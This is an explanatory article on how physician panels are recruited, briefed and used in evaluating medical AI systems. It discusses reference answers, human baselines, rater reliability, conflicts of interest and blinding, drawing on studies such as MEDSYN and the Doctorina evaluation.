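# Testing medical AI with physician panels: recruitment, consensus answers, offline evaluation and what a few experts can show

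## What physicians do in an evaluation of medical AI

A physician panel is the group of doctors whose judgements are recorded in an evaluation of a medical AI system. The system may answer patients' questions, draft a discharge summary, or read a set of scans and name a disease. Most such systems are now built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text, often with images, and write free text in reply to a request. Doctors' time is scarce and expensive, so panels tend to be small, and quite often two or three senior physicians provide all the human judgement in a study. How much their judgement can show depends on the job they did, because writing the answer key supports different conclusions from sitting the test.

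### Why exam questions are not enough

Testing a medical LLM on licensing examination questions doesn't require a physician panel. These examinations consist largely of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so a program can mark thousands of them at almost no cost. MedQA, a widely used question set, is modeled on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. LLMs now score near the maximum on tests of this kind. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national examination, with no significant difference between any two of them. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares fourteen current models and reports that the strongest exceeded the human-expert score on MedQA.

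It is less clear what such a score measures. Part of the score comes from the answer options. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites an experiment in which the performance of medical LLMs fell by 39.43% when they had to write an answer instead of picking one. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cites work in which models sometimes chose the correct answer even though key parts of the question were missing. Memorization may also raise scores, since the questions circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a mostly Google team, therefore treats fixed-answer questions as a necessary start that cannot validate real-world performance.

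Fresh, secret questions would address memorisation but not the limits of the multiple-choice format. In practice, doctors have no list of options to choose from, several plans for the same patient may be acceptable, and a plan can be dangerous because of what it omits. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Following the AI's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A multiple-choice question cannot detect such omissions because its options already list every possible answer.

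Automatic text comparison is not enough either. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the short word sequences that a system's answer shares with a model answer. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that these metrics may penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. Newer metrics that compare meaning can still miss a negation or a wrong number, either of which could matter a great deal in a prescription. So somebody with clinical knowledge has to read what the system wrote, or at least check the program that evaluates it.

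### Four roles

Before a test is used, physicians can check that each case is complete and that a competent doctor could answer from it. A case is a single test item, made up of a patient description or question and any images and results. In NOHARM, specialists from different institutions reviewed each case, and a case entered the test only if all of its reviewers independently approved it. Their review led to small changes in 61% of cases. Without such checks, errors in a test can distort its results. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which models compute medical risk scores from patient notes, and whose answer key came partly from an LLM. At least 27% of the answers in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to compute, and marking against the old key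 understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Case checking supports the claim that a wrong answer is the system's fault and not the test's, but it doesn't measure how good the system is.

Physicians can also set the reference answer, which the evaluation counts as correct. For *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's replies. Wu and colleagues had three physicians per case rate possible actions on a nine-point scale, collecting 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions. The system's score then measures its agreement with those experts, which equals accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right.

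*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, found that in 33 of 44 studies the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the AI had read. In cadaver data in the review, readers of a single X-ray film detected 16% of the disease that tissue examination confirmed. An AI system could agree perfectly with such readers and still miss most of the infected teeth.

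A physician who takes the same test as the system supplies a human baseline, which supports a comparison only with those physicians under those conditions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote management plans with access to their usual non-AI references. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, gave a group of physicians ample time and free access to references, and their answers showed that doctors can do better than the ordinary online replies. Reports often leave out such conditions. The audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 reports on tests for models that answer questions about images, medical and otherwise. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations,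 reports should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the investigators recruited them and what resources they could use. None of these items is specific to chemistry or biology.

Finally, a physician can act as a rater, someone who scores answers written by an AI system or another person. Raters usually work from a rubric, a written set of criteria. The six physicians in *AI Consilium* (2026) scored the reasoning, the specialist opinion and the final report from 0 to 3 on each criterion. They were blinded, meaning that they saw the outputs in random order and without the models' names. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians to compare an LLM's summary of a visit with a doctor's, without telling them which was which. Ratings like these can support a claim about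 the text, for instance that experienced readers find it accurate and useful, but they can't establish whether patients would fare better.

Small panels tempt investigators to use the same person twice. The damage depends on the pairing:

- A physician who checked a case has probably read the diagnosis and can no longer sit the test on it.
- A physician who wrote the reference answers and then takes the test scores well by agreeing with herself.
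- If she instead goes on to rate the system's output, her own answer is already in her mind, and a different but equally good plan may lose marks. This pull of an answer already seen is called anchoring.

The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Analysis for Pleural Effusion Detection on Thoracic Ultrasound* describes a related problem called incorporation bias. This bias may make agreement too high when a system is judged against experts' readings of the same images used to train it.

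Investigators can limit some of this bias by hiding earlier answers from the physicians. The three physicians who settled the disputed MedCalc-Bench answers had co-written the audit, so they had a reason to hope for errors. Ye and colleagues hid both the original answer and the proposed replacement from them, so neither could anchor their judgment. However, only one physician reviewed each disputed case, and another might have reached a different answer.

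### Two meanings of reliability

Studies use the word "reliability" for two largely unrelated properties. One is the consistency of the panel, meaning whether different raters give the same judgement on the same item and whether one rater gives the same judgement again a month later. Agreement is often poor. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say two physicians commonly diverge by 30–40% or more in a rating task, and that doctors varied widely in diagnosing pneumonia, breast cancer and psychiatric illness long before they began evaluating AI systems.

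The other property is the system's dependability, meaning that it gives sound answers across the range of cases it will meet and gives them again when someone repeats the request. LLMs are not automatically dependable, because they normally generate text with some randomness. Details that should not matter also affect their answers. When Wu and colleagues changed their cases in ways that specialists had judged irrelevant to the correct advice, every model's performance fell.

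Medical AI systems can give different answers when run repeatedly on the same case. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of systems that judge how urgently a patient needs care, an LLM with web search changed its prediction between runs on 13 of 50 scenarios. The system under study did much better, matching the reference urgency on all ten runs in 47 of the 50. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two LLMs tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At the more random of two settings, the larger model placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and on all 43 the set of orders differed between runs. In 28 of them, the recorded value, the dose or the substance changed. In 22 of the 43, the automatic score was a fail on every run, so someone looking only at the score would not have noticed the differences.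 These were small models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, and Bellibatlu and colleagues say only that such divergence exists, not how common it is elsewhere.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that, of the models tested, Gemma 2 changed its answers least when the prompt's wording changed but was also the least accurate, at 33.0–43.5%.

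Physicians on a panel can agree perfectly when an erratic system is tested on a single run that happened to go well. A stable system can also look erratic if the physicians rate it inconsistently. High agreement between physicians is evidence about how consistently they rate, so investigators who want to know about the system have to vary the cases and repeat the runs.

### The MEDSYN human study

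*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two senior physicians as a human baseline for LLMs that can read images. MEDSYN is a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule, and contains 452 hard cases. Of these, 398 are in English and come from the Case Records series of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The other 54 come from the *National Medical Journal of China*. Each case combines a patient's history with an average of 8.42 images, such as laboratory tables, scans and microscope slides. Clinicians checked the cases and dropped those with unreadable or insufficient evidence. The correct diagnosis came from the published report or, if the report did not state one, from a clinician who had read it in full.

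Both physicians were unpaid volunteers, one man and one woman, with 35 and 41 years of clinical experience. Each was board-certified in the country where they practised. After a standard briefing and two practice cases that did not count, they worked through the 398 English cases on a local set-up without internet access. This evaluation also used stored records, so nothing a model wrote could reach a patient.

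For each case, the two physicians were instructed to give a differential diagnosis, a list of plausible diseases ranked by likelihood. After they had done so, the interface revealed a multiple-choice question with the final diagnosis among the options, and the physicians agreed on one answer. GPT-5, an LLM, had proposed the wrong options, and it also judged whether each differential contained the correct disease or a very close equivalent. The models did the same two tasks. The scores below are for the pair of physicians, the four models that did best on the final diagnosis, and the best open-source model.

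| English cases | Correct disease in the differential (%) | Correct final diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior physicians, joint answer | 77.13 | 72.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.92 | 64.57 |
| GPT-o3 | 86.15 | 64.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.60 | 62.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.55 | 60.45 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 73.55 | 49.87 |

The physicians beat the best model by 7.54 percentage points on the final diagnosis, a difference of 30 cases out of 398, but trailed GPT-5.2 by more than 11 points on the differential diagnosis. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could list plausible diseases but had trouble weighing the evidence to settle on one. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

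That may be right, but some of the gap came from reading the images. When the models received experts' written findings instead of the raw images, GPT-o3's score rose to 75.38% and GPT-5.2's to 75.13%, both above the physicians' score. The physicians never took that version of the test, so the comparison is uneven. Chen and colleagues also refined the answer options to remove shortcuts that models could exploit, which may have made the questions harder for models than for people.

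The senior physicians' score of 72.11% must be an average over cases, because according to the appendix they gave one agreed answer per case. The main text calls it their "mean accuracy", which sounds like the average of two people's scores. Chen and colleagues do not report individual answers, first impressions or the number of disagreements, so what either physician would have scored alone is unknown. It could be a good deal lower. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians were right on 73.3% of questions answered by one physician and 91.7% of questions answered by two, with a ruling where the two disagreed. The two groups had different questions, and the first had only 30, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

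According to the appendix, the two physicians gave a joint answer "to ensure reliability". Their discussion may well have corrected small mistakes, but the joint answer doesn't show how closely they agreed beforehand. It also has no bearing on whether a model would give the same answers again.

Much else in the protocol is open. The cases span 17 specialties, and the paper gives the physicians' years of practice but not their fields. A cardiologist and a neurologist might have scored differently from two general internists. Other open questions are whether either physician had already read some of the cases in the journal or helped to check them, how long they spent on each case, how much working without reference materials lowered their scores, and whose answer prevailed when they disagreed. It is also uncertain whether GPT-5 marked their differentials as fairly as it marked those of its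 own successor, and how much the 72.11% would have changed with two other senior physicians.

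## Choosing and recruiting the physicians

Anyone who claims that an AI system is "as good as a physician" has to say which physicians they mean. In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 senior clinicians to rate six care plans for one patient with complicated type 2 diabetes. Four plans came from AI systems, including the team's own CDTD-Agent, and two came from attending physicians, one at a tertiary hospital (a large referral centre) and one at a primary care institution. The raters scored each plan from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions without knowing who had written it.

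CDTD-Agent scored significantly higher than one of the physicians on six of the eight dimensions, but significantly higher than the other on only two. On safety, it scored 0.70 points above one doctor and 0.07 below the other. If the team had recruited only one of them, the system might have looked clearly better than a physician or about equal to one, depending on whom they picked. The results tables label the physicians Doctor 1 and Doctor 2 and don't show which of them worked where.

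### Specialty

Physicians who write reference answers or rate treatment advice need to know the field well enough to notice an outdated drug or a missing test. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1*, matched raters closely to the subject by having six board-certified urologists score four LLMs' answers to 59 urology questions.

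Matching physicians to a test is much harder when the test is broad. No two people could be specialists in all 17 of MEDSYN's fields. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) describes a chatbot that covers 14 conditions, from malaria to depression. Physicians in Dhaka were asked to try it and fill in a questionnaire. Of the 16 who gave a specialty, ten practised general medicine and none practised psychiatry, although two of the 14 conditions are mental disorders.

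A specialist isn't always the better choice, though. If family doctors would use the system, they are the fair human baseline, and a specialist rater may mark an answer down for leaving out tests that no family doctor would order. It is sensible to have specialists in the disease write the reference answers and to use whoever does the job now as the human baseline.

A panel that mixes specialties can also leave physicians judging treatments outside their own field, as probably happened to some of Zhang's raters. The 30 raters worked in endocrinology or traditional Chinese medicine, and all of them scored both the drug treatment and the herbal treatment. The table of rater characteristics leaves out specialty, so a reader can't tell how many raters this affected, or whether endocrinologists scored the drug plans differently from the other raters.

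### Are senior doctors better?

Investigators often prefer senior doctors because they have seen more rare diseases and readers tend to trust them. MEDSYN's two physicians had 76 years of practice between them, and all of Zhang's raters were associate chief physicians or higher. But years in practice are a poor guide to the quality of a doctor's care.

The classic review, *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* (2005), covers 62 evaluations. Performance fell with years in practice on every outcome in 32 of them and rose on every outcome in only one. Later results are more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers studies from June 2004, when the earlier search ended, to November 2020. Of its 63 evaluations, 27 found at least a partly positive association between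 experience and quality, 22 found none, and 14 found a negative or partly negative one. The clearest benefit of experience was in safety, particularly in surgery.

The evidence on physician age is similar. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 observational studies. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, but the three studies of non-surgical care suggested lower mortality among patients of younger physicians. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate in ten studies and severe or critical in the rest.

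Individual studies also conflict on whether more experienced physicians perform better. In *The Impact of Emergency Physician Seniority on Clinical Efficiency*, emergency physicians with more than ten years' experience used fewer diagnostic procedures and had lower patient mortality, though all three hospitals belonged to one system. In *Knowledge of Medical Education on Maternal and Child Primary-Care Among Physicians*, doctors under 35, or with less than ten years' service, scored better than their seniors. Such results are hard to interpret partly because "years in practice" combines several factors. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists possible decline in memory, distance from training, changes in medical standards, the number of patients seen and a narrowing of practice. These mostly increase together, so researchers can rarely separate their effects.

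Treating patients is also a different job from marking an LLM's answers, and none of this research looked at doctors on evaluation panels. The nearest match is probably *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, in which physicians judged whether abstracts claimed too much. Older physicians did worse. Physicians who had led research projects were better at catching overstatement but tended to be too harsh on sound abstracts. Raters with the same habit would catch more of a system's unsupported claims but also penalise some good answers.

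Senior doctors may also be harder to sway. In *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses*, reading a case report changed junior physicians' answers to emergency scenarios. Among physicians with more than 15 years' experience, none of 25 comparisons showed a significant change. If that holds up, senior raters might resist anchoring better, but they might also be slower to adopt a rubric they disagree with. The analysis was exploratory, though, and the senior subgroup may have been too small to show a significant change.

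So seniority alone is a weak reason to treat a physician's answer as correct. Recent experience with the kind of patient in the test seems a better criterion, although the evidence for it is also limited. In *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, Japanese trainees' scores on written cases rose steeply over the first 100 to 200 patients they had seen and then levelled off. That result is for beginners, so it can't show how much experience a specialist needs.

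"Senior" doesn't have a fixed meaning either. Two of Zhang's 30 senior clinicians had ten years' experience or less. The right human baseline also depends on whom the system would help. If junior doctors would consult it on night shifts, comparing it with people who have practised for 35 years doesn't show whether it outperforms its users.

### Country and care setting

Good advice depends partly on what a clinic can do, so physicians at a teaching hospital in Boston might well accept answers that are impractical in a Nigerian clinic. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) tested two LLMs that HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, had adapted for questions about maternal health and vaccination. Two Nigerian physicians compared them with the unadapted model, Meta's Llama 3.1. One rater objected that the unadapted model recommended ultrasound scans too often to be practical for rural clinics.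 Another comment was that the vaccination model's answer understated how power cuts limit the time available for preparing vaccines.

A panel from the right country can still leave out relevant professions or workplaces. Ajibade and colleagues suggest that a future panel include midwives or community health workers. Zhang and colleagues present their system partly as a way to fill gaps in primary care, yet 28 of their 30 raters worked at hospitals of China's highest grade and none at a first-level hospital. Yan and colleagues used six urologists, all academics, and warn that such raters may favour formal medical prose.

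It is less clear how far region changes doctors' judgements in general. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), 52 physicians ranked answers to patients' questions from the online forum Reddit. Each physician saw three questions, each with three unlabelled answers: one by a verified physician on the forum, one by GPT-4.0 and one by Meta AI. GPT-4.0 had the best mean rank (1.63, where 1 is best), followed by Meta AI (1.83) and the forum physicians (2.53). Human answers came last in every region and at every level of experience.

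That finding may not apply to doctors worldwide, because 25 of the 52 respondents worked in North America, while Europe and a separate category called "Americas" had one each. The abstract gives Meta AI a mean rank of 1.75 in the Americas, but one person ranking three sets of answers can't produce that number, and the results section gives 1.67. Experience was also uneven, with 28 respondents under five years in practice and nine over 15. Brooks and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the subgroups and call the differences descriptive, so their study can't establish whether region or experience matters.

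### How many physicians

Tabassum and Kaiser analysed questionnaires from 17 physicians and defend the number by stating that 10 to 20 experts are considered sufficient for structured studies of clinical usability. They give no reference, and the range seems based more on the sample they ended up with than on a calculation. It may be a fine rule of thumb for usability, since a dozen doctors trying out a chatbot will probably run into most of its obvious faults. But it does not justify using 10 to 20 physicians to measure accuracy or to estimate what share of doctors would trust the system.

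Other teams did not calculate the number of physicians they needed either. Brooks and colleagues aimed for at least 50 completed surveys for practical reasons. Ajibade and colleagues did a power calculation, which estimates the sample needed to detect an effect of a given size, but they did it for the number of questions, not the number of raters.

The diabetes study suggests that the number of raters needed depends on what they are rating. Zhang and colleagues report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. For a single rater, it was 0.771 on the appropriateness of the drug treatment and only 0.045 on the diagnosis. For the average of all 30 raters, it was 0.990 and 0.585. By a standard formula, if one rater has an ICC of *r*, the average of *k* raters has an ICC of *kr* / (1 + (*k*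 − 1)*r*). Three raters would therefore have reached about 0.91 on drug treatment, which is adequate, but only about 0.12 on diagnosis, which is nearly useless.

An ICC can be low because the answers being rated are similar, even if the doctors were careful and held similar views. On diagnosis, the six plans' mean scores ranged only from 3.70 to 4.33, so there was little difference to detect. On drug treatment, they ranged from 1.37 to 4.07. The number of raters a study needs therefore depends on how far apart the answers are, which investigators can estimate from a small pilot. Zhang's estimates are rough because they come from one case and six plans. The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 0.771 runs from 0.556 to 0.953.

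Adding raters also doesn't widen the range of patients, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Their 30 raters each read six plans, for a total of 180 readings. With the same number of readings, three raters could have read six plans for each of ten patients. That would probably have been better for learning about the system, although three raters would have struggled to detect differences between the plans on diagnosis. Much larger panels exist, such as the 262 physicians who worked on OpenAI's HealthBench, but most academic teams will have to choose between more raters and more cases.

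### Recruitment, pay and conflicts of interest

Four of these studies found their physicians in quite different ways.

| Study | Physicians | Route | Connection to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 6 | Peer-review roster of a national society | No financial ties to the companies behind the models |
| Ajibade and colleagues | 2 | Co-authors of the study | Both work for the developer |
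| Tabassum and Kaiser | 17 | In-person approach to hospital physicians in Dhaka | Knew that the research team had built the chatbot |
| Brooks and colleagues | 52 | Email lists and professional networks, with invitations passed on to colleagues | None reported |

A society's roster is the most convincing of these routes for a panel of raters, because it partly removes the choice from the investigators and draws on more than one hospital. Yan and colleagues also excluded anyone who had co-authored commercial work on AI. But a peer-review roster attracts a certain kind of doctor, which may be why all six were academics.

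Tabassum and Kaiser screened 30 physicians, excluded ten for having less than six years' experience, and approached the remaining 20 in person. All 20 agreed to take part, though three did not finish the questionnaire. Few email invitations could match that response. But physicians find it harder to be blunt about a chatbot when its makers have asked them in person to take part, and Tabassum and Kaiser list this social desirability bias as a weakness.

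Their panel was a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. So was Brooks's, and there the invitation mentioned that the study would compare physicians' answers with AI's, which may have drawn in doctors who already liked or disliked the technology. Doctors don't have to be typical to give a correct reference answer. But a claim such as "physicians prefer the LLM's answers" is about doctors in general, and a convenience sample gives it little support, however carefully each person reads.

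Ajibade's raters had the closest ties to the system. One is HelpMum's medical director and the other is a physician there. The paper discloses their affiliation and dual role, yet it calls them independent and declares no competing interests. Neither rater knew which model had written an answer, and their scores don't look like an attempt to promote their employer. They rated the maternal health model above the unadapted one (4.27 against 4.07 out of 5) but the vaccination model below it (4.03 against 4.25). They also flagged 38 critical problems in the vaccination model's answers, against 13 in the unadapted model's.

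This is decent evidence against crude favouritism. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because staff may recognise the phrasing of a chatbot they work with. They may also share the developer's idea of a good answer, and even perfect blinding wouldn't remove that bias. Staff raters can be very useful while a team is improving its system, but for a published comparison, at least some of the raters should have no stake in the result.

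Pay has received much less attention. MEDSYN's two volunteers and Brooks's respondents were unpaid, though Brooks's had only three questions each. Unpaid work keeps costs down and avoids a financial tie, but it favours people with spare time, an interest in AI or a friend on the research team. Paying by the hour or by the case would widen the pool, but paying by the case gives people a reason to hurry. Authorship is also a reward, and it may be worth more to the physician if the findings are striking.

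Finding willing doctors is hard, so teams may be tempted to reuse the same ones. GPAgentBench-2K, another medical benchmark, reports the same sex and years of experience for its two physicians as MEDSYN does, though this may be a coincidence. If the same two people served on both, any gap in their knowledge would affect both comparisons, so a system's good results against them on one benchmark would not be fully independent support for its good results on the other. Reuse also has advantages, because the physicians already know the procedure and a constant human baseline makes the two tests easier to compare. It becomes a problem when readers don't know about it and count one pair of doctors as two.

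### Screening before admission

The usual screen is a minimum number of years in practice, such as the six that Tabassum and Kaiser required. A knowledge test might work better, since years in practice are only weakly related to quality. *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a study of 7,089 American general internists and almost 900,000 of their patients. Patients whose physician scored in the top quarter on a knowledge assessment were less likely to receive low-value services. More knowledgeable physicians may differ in other ways too, but the result at least links a test score to the care patients received.

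For a panel, a few trial cases with well-established answers could serve the same purpose. But investigators may end up admitting doctors who think as they do, and agreement within the panel will then look better than it would among other competent physicians. In a human baseline, screening also means that the system is compared with doctors who do well on this sort of test. Screening is still acceptable if the team sets the pass mark in advance, keeps the trial cases out of the final score and reports how many candidates failed.

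### What a report should state about its panel

For a medical panel, readers need rather more than the general items in *STREAM (ChemBio)*:

- what each physician did in the evaluation, and whether anyone had more than one role;
- each physician's specialty and years in practice, and how recently they treated patients like those in the test;
- the country and the type of hospital or clinic where they work;
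- how many physicians the team approached, how many declined, failed a screen or dropped out, and why the team settled on that number;
- the recruitment route, and what the invitation revealed about the study;
- any payment, including authorship;
- any job with the developer, money from it or part in building the system or its training data;
- other benchmarks on which the same people have worked.

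With only two physicians, a list this detailed could identify them, so the team should ask for their consent or give ranges instead of exact figures. The two physicians' specialties would have been more useful than their sex for interpreting MEDSYN's human score.

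## Briefing the physicians and controlling what they see

Before the first case, investigators have to explain the task to the physicians and decide what will appear on their screens. Both affect the scores, and mistakes are hard to correct because an answer can keep influencing a physician who has read it.

### What the briefing should settle

A briefing should say what the system is for and who will read its output. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three specialists score six LLMs' answers to questions about a rare autoimmune disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. A text-analysis tool rated DeepSeek's answers the easiest to read, suitable for readers of about 13, but the specialists gave their highest readability score to Gemini, whose prose was closer to what clinicians expect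 of professional writing. If the answers are for patients, the raters probably need explicit instructions to judge on a patient's behalf. The briefing should not reveal which result the team hopes for.

Physicians who take the test themselves need to know what they must produce. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested Doctorina, a commercial system that interviews patients by text and recommends what to do. For the human baseline, eight physicians in Poland questioned a simulated patient, then submitted a most likely diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, further tests and an initial treatment. The day before, each could try the interface on one case that did not count, much like MEDSYN's two practice cases. Without practice, a physician struggling with an unfamiliar screen can look like a poor diagnostician.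 Practice results should be left out of the score for the same reason.

The instructions also have to match the scoring. *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (Bulla, Scocco and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots with eye doctors on questions from viewers of a Brazilian YouTube channel. The team told the specialists it recruited to be concise, but only answers that went beyond what the question called for could get the top score for completeness. The doctors' median score was 2 out of 3, while three of the four chatbots had a median of 3. The team had also asked the chatbots to be brief, but they wrote long answers anyway, so some of the gap may be due to the doctors following the instruction.

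Each score on the scale needs an anchor, a short description of what earns it. Bulla's ten-point accuracy scale defined every second score only by the one below it, so a 4 was "slightly better than 3" and a 10 was "better than 9". Two raters could easily differ by a point without disagreeing about the answer. Nkansah's five categories are more useful. "Adequate" means essential tests or basic treatment that meet the patient's main needs, "Poor" covers important omissions, and "Very Poor" includes treatment that is highly likely to make the patient worse. Worked examples help most at the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

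Some investigators prefer not to use fixed criteria. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians which of two answers was better, arguing that using a rubric means assuming in advance what makes an answer good. A comparison is also easier to explain to busy doctors than a rubric, but it can't show whether either answer was safe.

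Rules on skipping and abstaining can change results. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) asked eight urologists whether each of 60 research abstracts came from a person or an LLM, and allowed them to answer "unsure". They did so in only 14 of 480 judgements, and one reviewer gave nine of those answers. Only when the team left that reviewer out were abstracts from two of the three models significantly harder to classify than human ones. The briefing should say when abstaining is legitimate, for instance when a case falls outside the physician's field, and the protocol should fix in advance how an abstention counts. Nkansah and colleagues required physicians to finish every case they started, which stops people from dropping the hard cases but forces some guesses.

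### Training raters without training away their disagreements

Li and colleagues' procedure is a good model for a small panel. Two ophthalmologists and a neurologist attended a training session and received a manual that described, with examples, the five dimensions they would score: accuracy, completeness, readability, safety and humanity. The team removed the model names from all 120 answers, put the answers into one display format and numbered them at random. Each rater saw the answers in a different random order and scored every one from 1 to 5 on each dimension, without contacting the other raters or seeing their scores. Agreement was moderate to good, with a single-rater ICC between 0.535 and 0.759.

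Calibration training removes disagreements that come from raters interpreting the scale differently. It can also teach raters a shared view, in which case their agreement overstates how much other doctors would agree.

The safety scores in this study may be an example. The scale defined a 5 as completely safe, with no potential risks. The six models' mean scores were between 3.85 and 3.98, and the standard deviations were small enough to fit 336 scores of 4, 24 scores of 3 and no 5s. In practice, the five-point scale had only two points. We can't tell from the scores whether the three physicians decided independently that no medical text is completely safe or picked up a reluctance to give 5s in the training session. They also worked at the same hospital and had chosen the questions together, so they may have thought alike before the training.

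It is reasonable to calibrate raters on what the scale means, but not on medical judgments. If one rater takes "safe" to mean harmless and another expects a list of warning signs, the manual should define the term. It shouldn't resolve disagreements about whether to start a drug, because doctors outside the study disagree about that too. The team can have raters score a few practice answers before any discussion and report how well those scores agree. With practice scores, the team would also have noticed the missing 5s in time to rewrite the anchor.

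### Who rates which cases

When every rater scores every system on every case, as in Li's study, a doctor who marks strictly lowers all the systems' scores alike, so strictness doesn't bias the comparison between them. The design doesn't correct for taste, though, so a rater who likes long answers will still favour the wordiest system.

Scoring everything is often too much work, so the team can divide the cases among the raters, as long as each rater scores all the systems on every case they take. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, each simulated patient record went to three randomly chosen clinicians who had written neither the notes nor the summary, and each of them rated both the AI summary and the clinician's. Feng and colleagues showed a physician answers from two randomly chosen systems at a time, so differences in how strict the physicians were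 mattered little there as well.

The Doctorina study shows what can go wrong. It compared Doctorina, a group of eight physicians and four general-purpose LLMs on 150 invented Polish-language cases. Reviewers scored Doctorina and the physicians in one block, and four other physicians reviewed the LLMs' answers in a later block.

| | Review block | Diagnostic tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
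| Doctorina | First | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Physicians | First | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Second | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Second | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Second | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Second | 72.1 | 62.9 |

Within the second block, the same reviewer scored all four LLMs on any given case, so differences in strictness between reviewers can't explain why Opus beat Gemini. But the four reviewers scored 104, 26, 15 and 5 cases. One physician supplied more than two thirds of the ratings, and five cases are too few to show whether the last reviewer marked differently. Only one reviewer rated each answer, so Nkansah and colleagues could not estimate agreement between reviewers.

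Comparisons across the blocks are even weaker. Doctorina trailed Opus by 0.8 points on tests and 2.9 on treatment. One category on the rating scale is worth 25 points, so reviewers who were one category stricter on one case in ten would lower a mean by 2.5 points, about the size of the gaps at the top of the table. The data can't show whether a system scored higher because it was better or because its reviewers were more lenient.

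Doctorina's lead of more than 22 points over the physicians is within one block and too large to dismiss in this way. But the reviewers could see which answers came from Doctorina and which from a doctor, and the surviving records don't show who rated what. The diagnostic result, 82.0% correct for Doctorina against 57.0% for the physicians, is probably more reliable, since matching a diagnosis to a stored reference answer leaves less room for bias than grading a treatment plan.

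### Blinding, and how it leaks

Removing names does not blind physicians if the length or wording of an answer still reveals its source. In Bulla's study, two retina specialists rated answers without being told the source, and correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written them 83.1% of the time. The human answers had a median of 47 words, compared with 98 to 240 for the chatbots, and one human answer ended by asking the viewer to share the channel's videos.

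Other physicians have done much worse at recognising AI text. The urologists in Hack's study identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, and those who felt confident were right no more often than the rest. Medical experts in *The detectability paradox* were about 60% accurate on medical reports. The surgeons in *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews* did better, though, recognising 73% of AI texts and 92% of human ones.

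How often physicians recognize AI-written text depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 clinicians read AI-written descriptions of fictional patients. With the most detailed prompting, they attributed none of the texts by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to an AI, but 28–31% of those by smaller models. Across all models, they attributed 14.7% of the texts to an AI with the most detailed prompting and 77.8% with the least detailed. A team therefore can't cite another study's recognition rate as proof that its own blinding worked.

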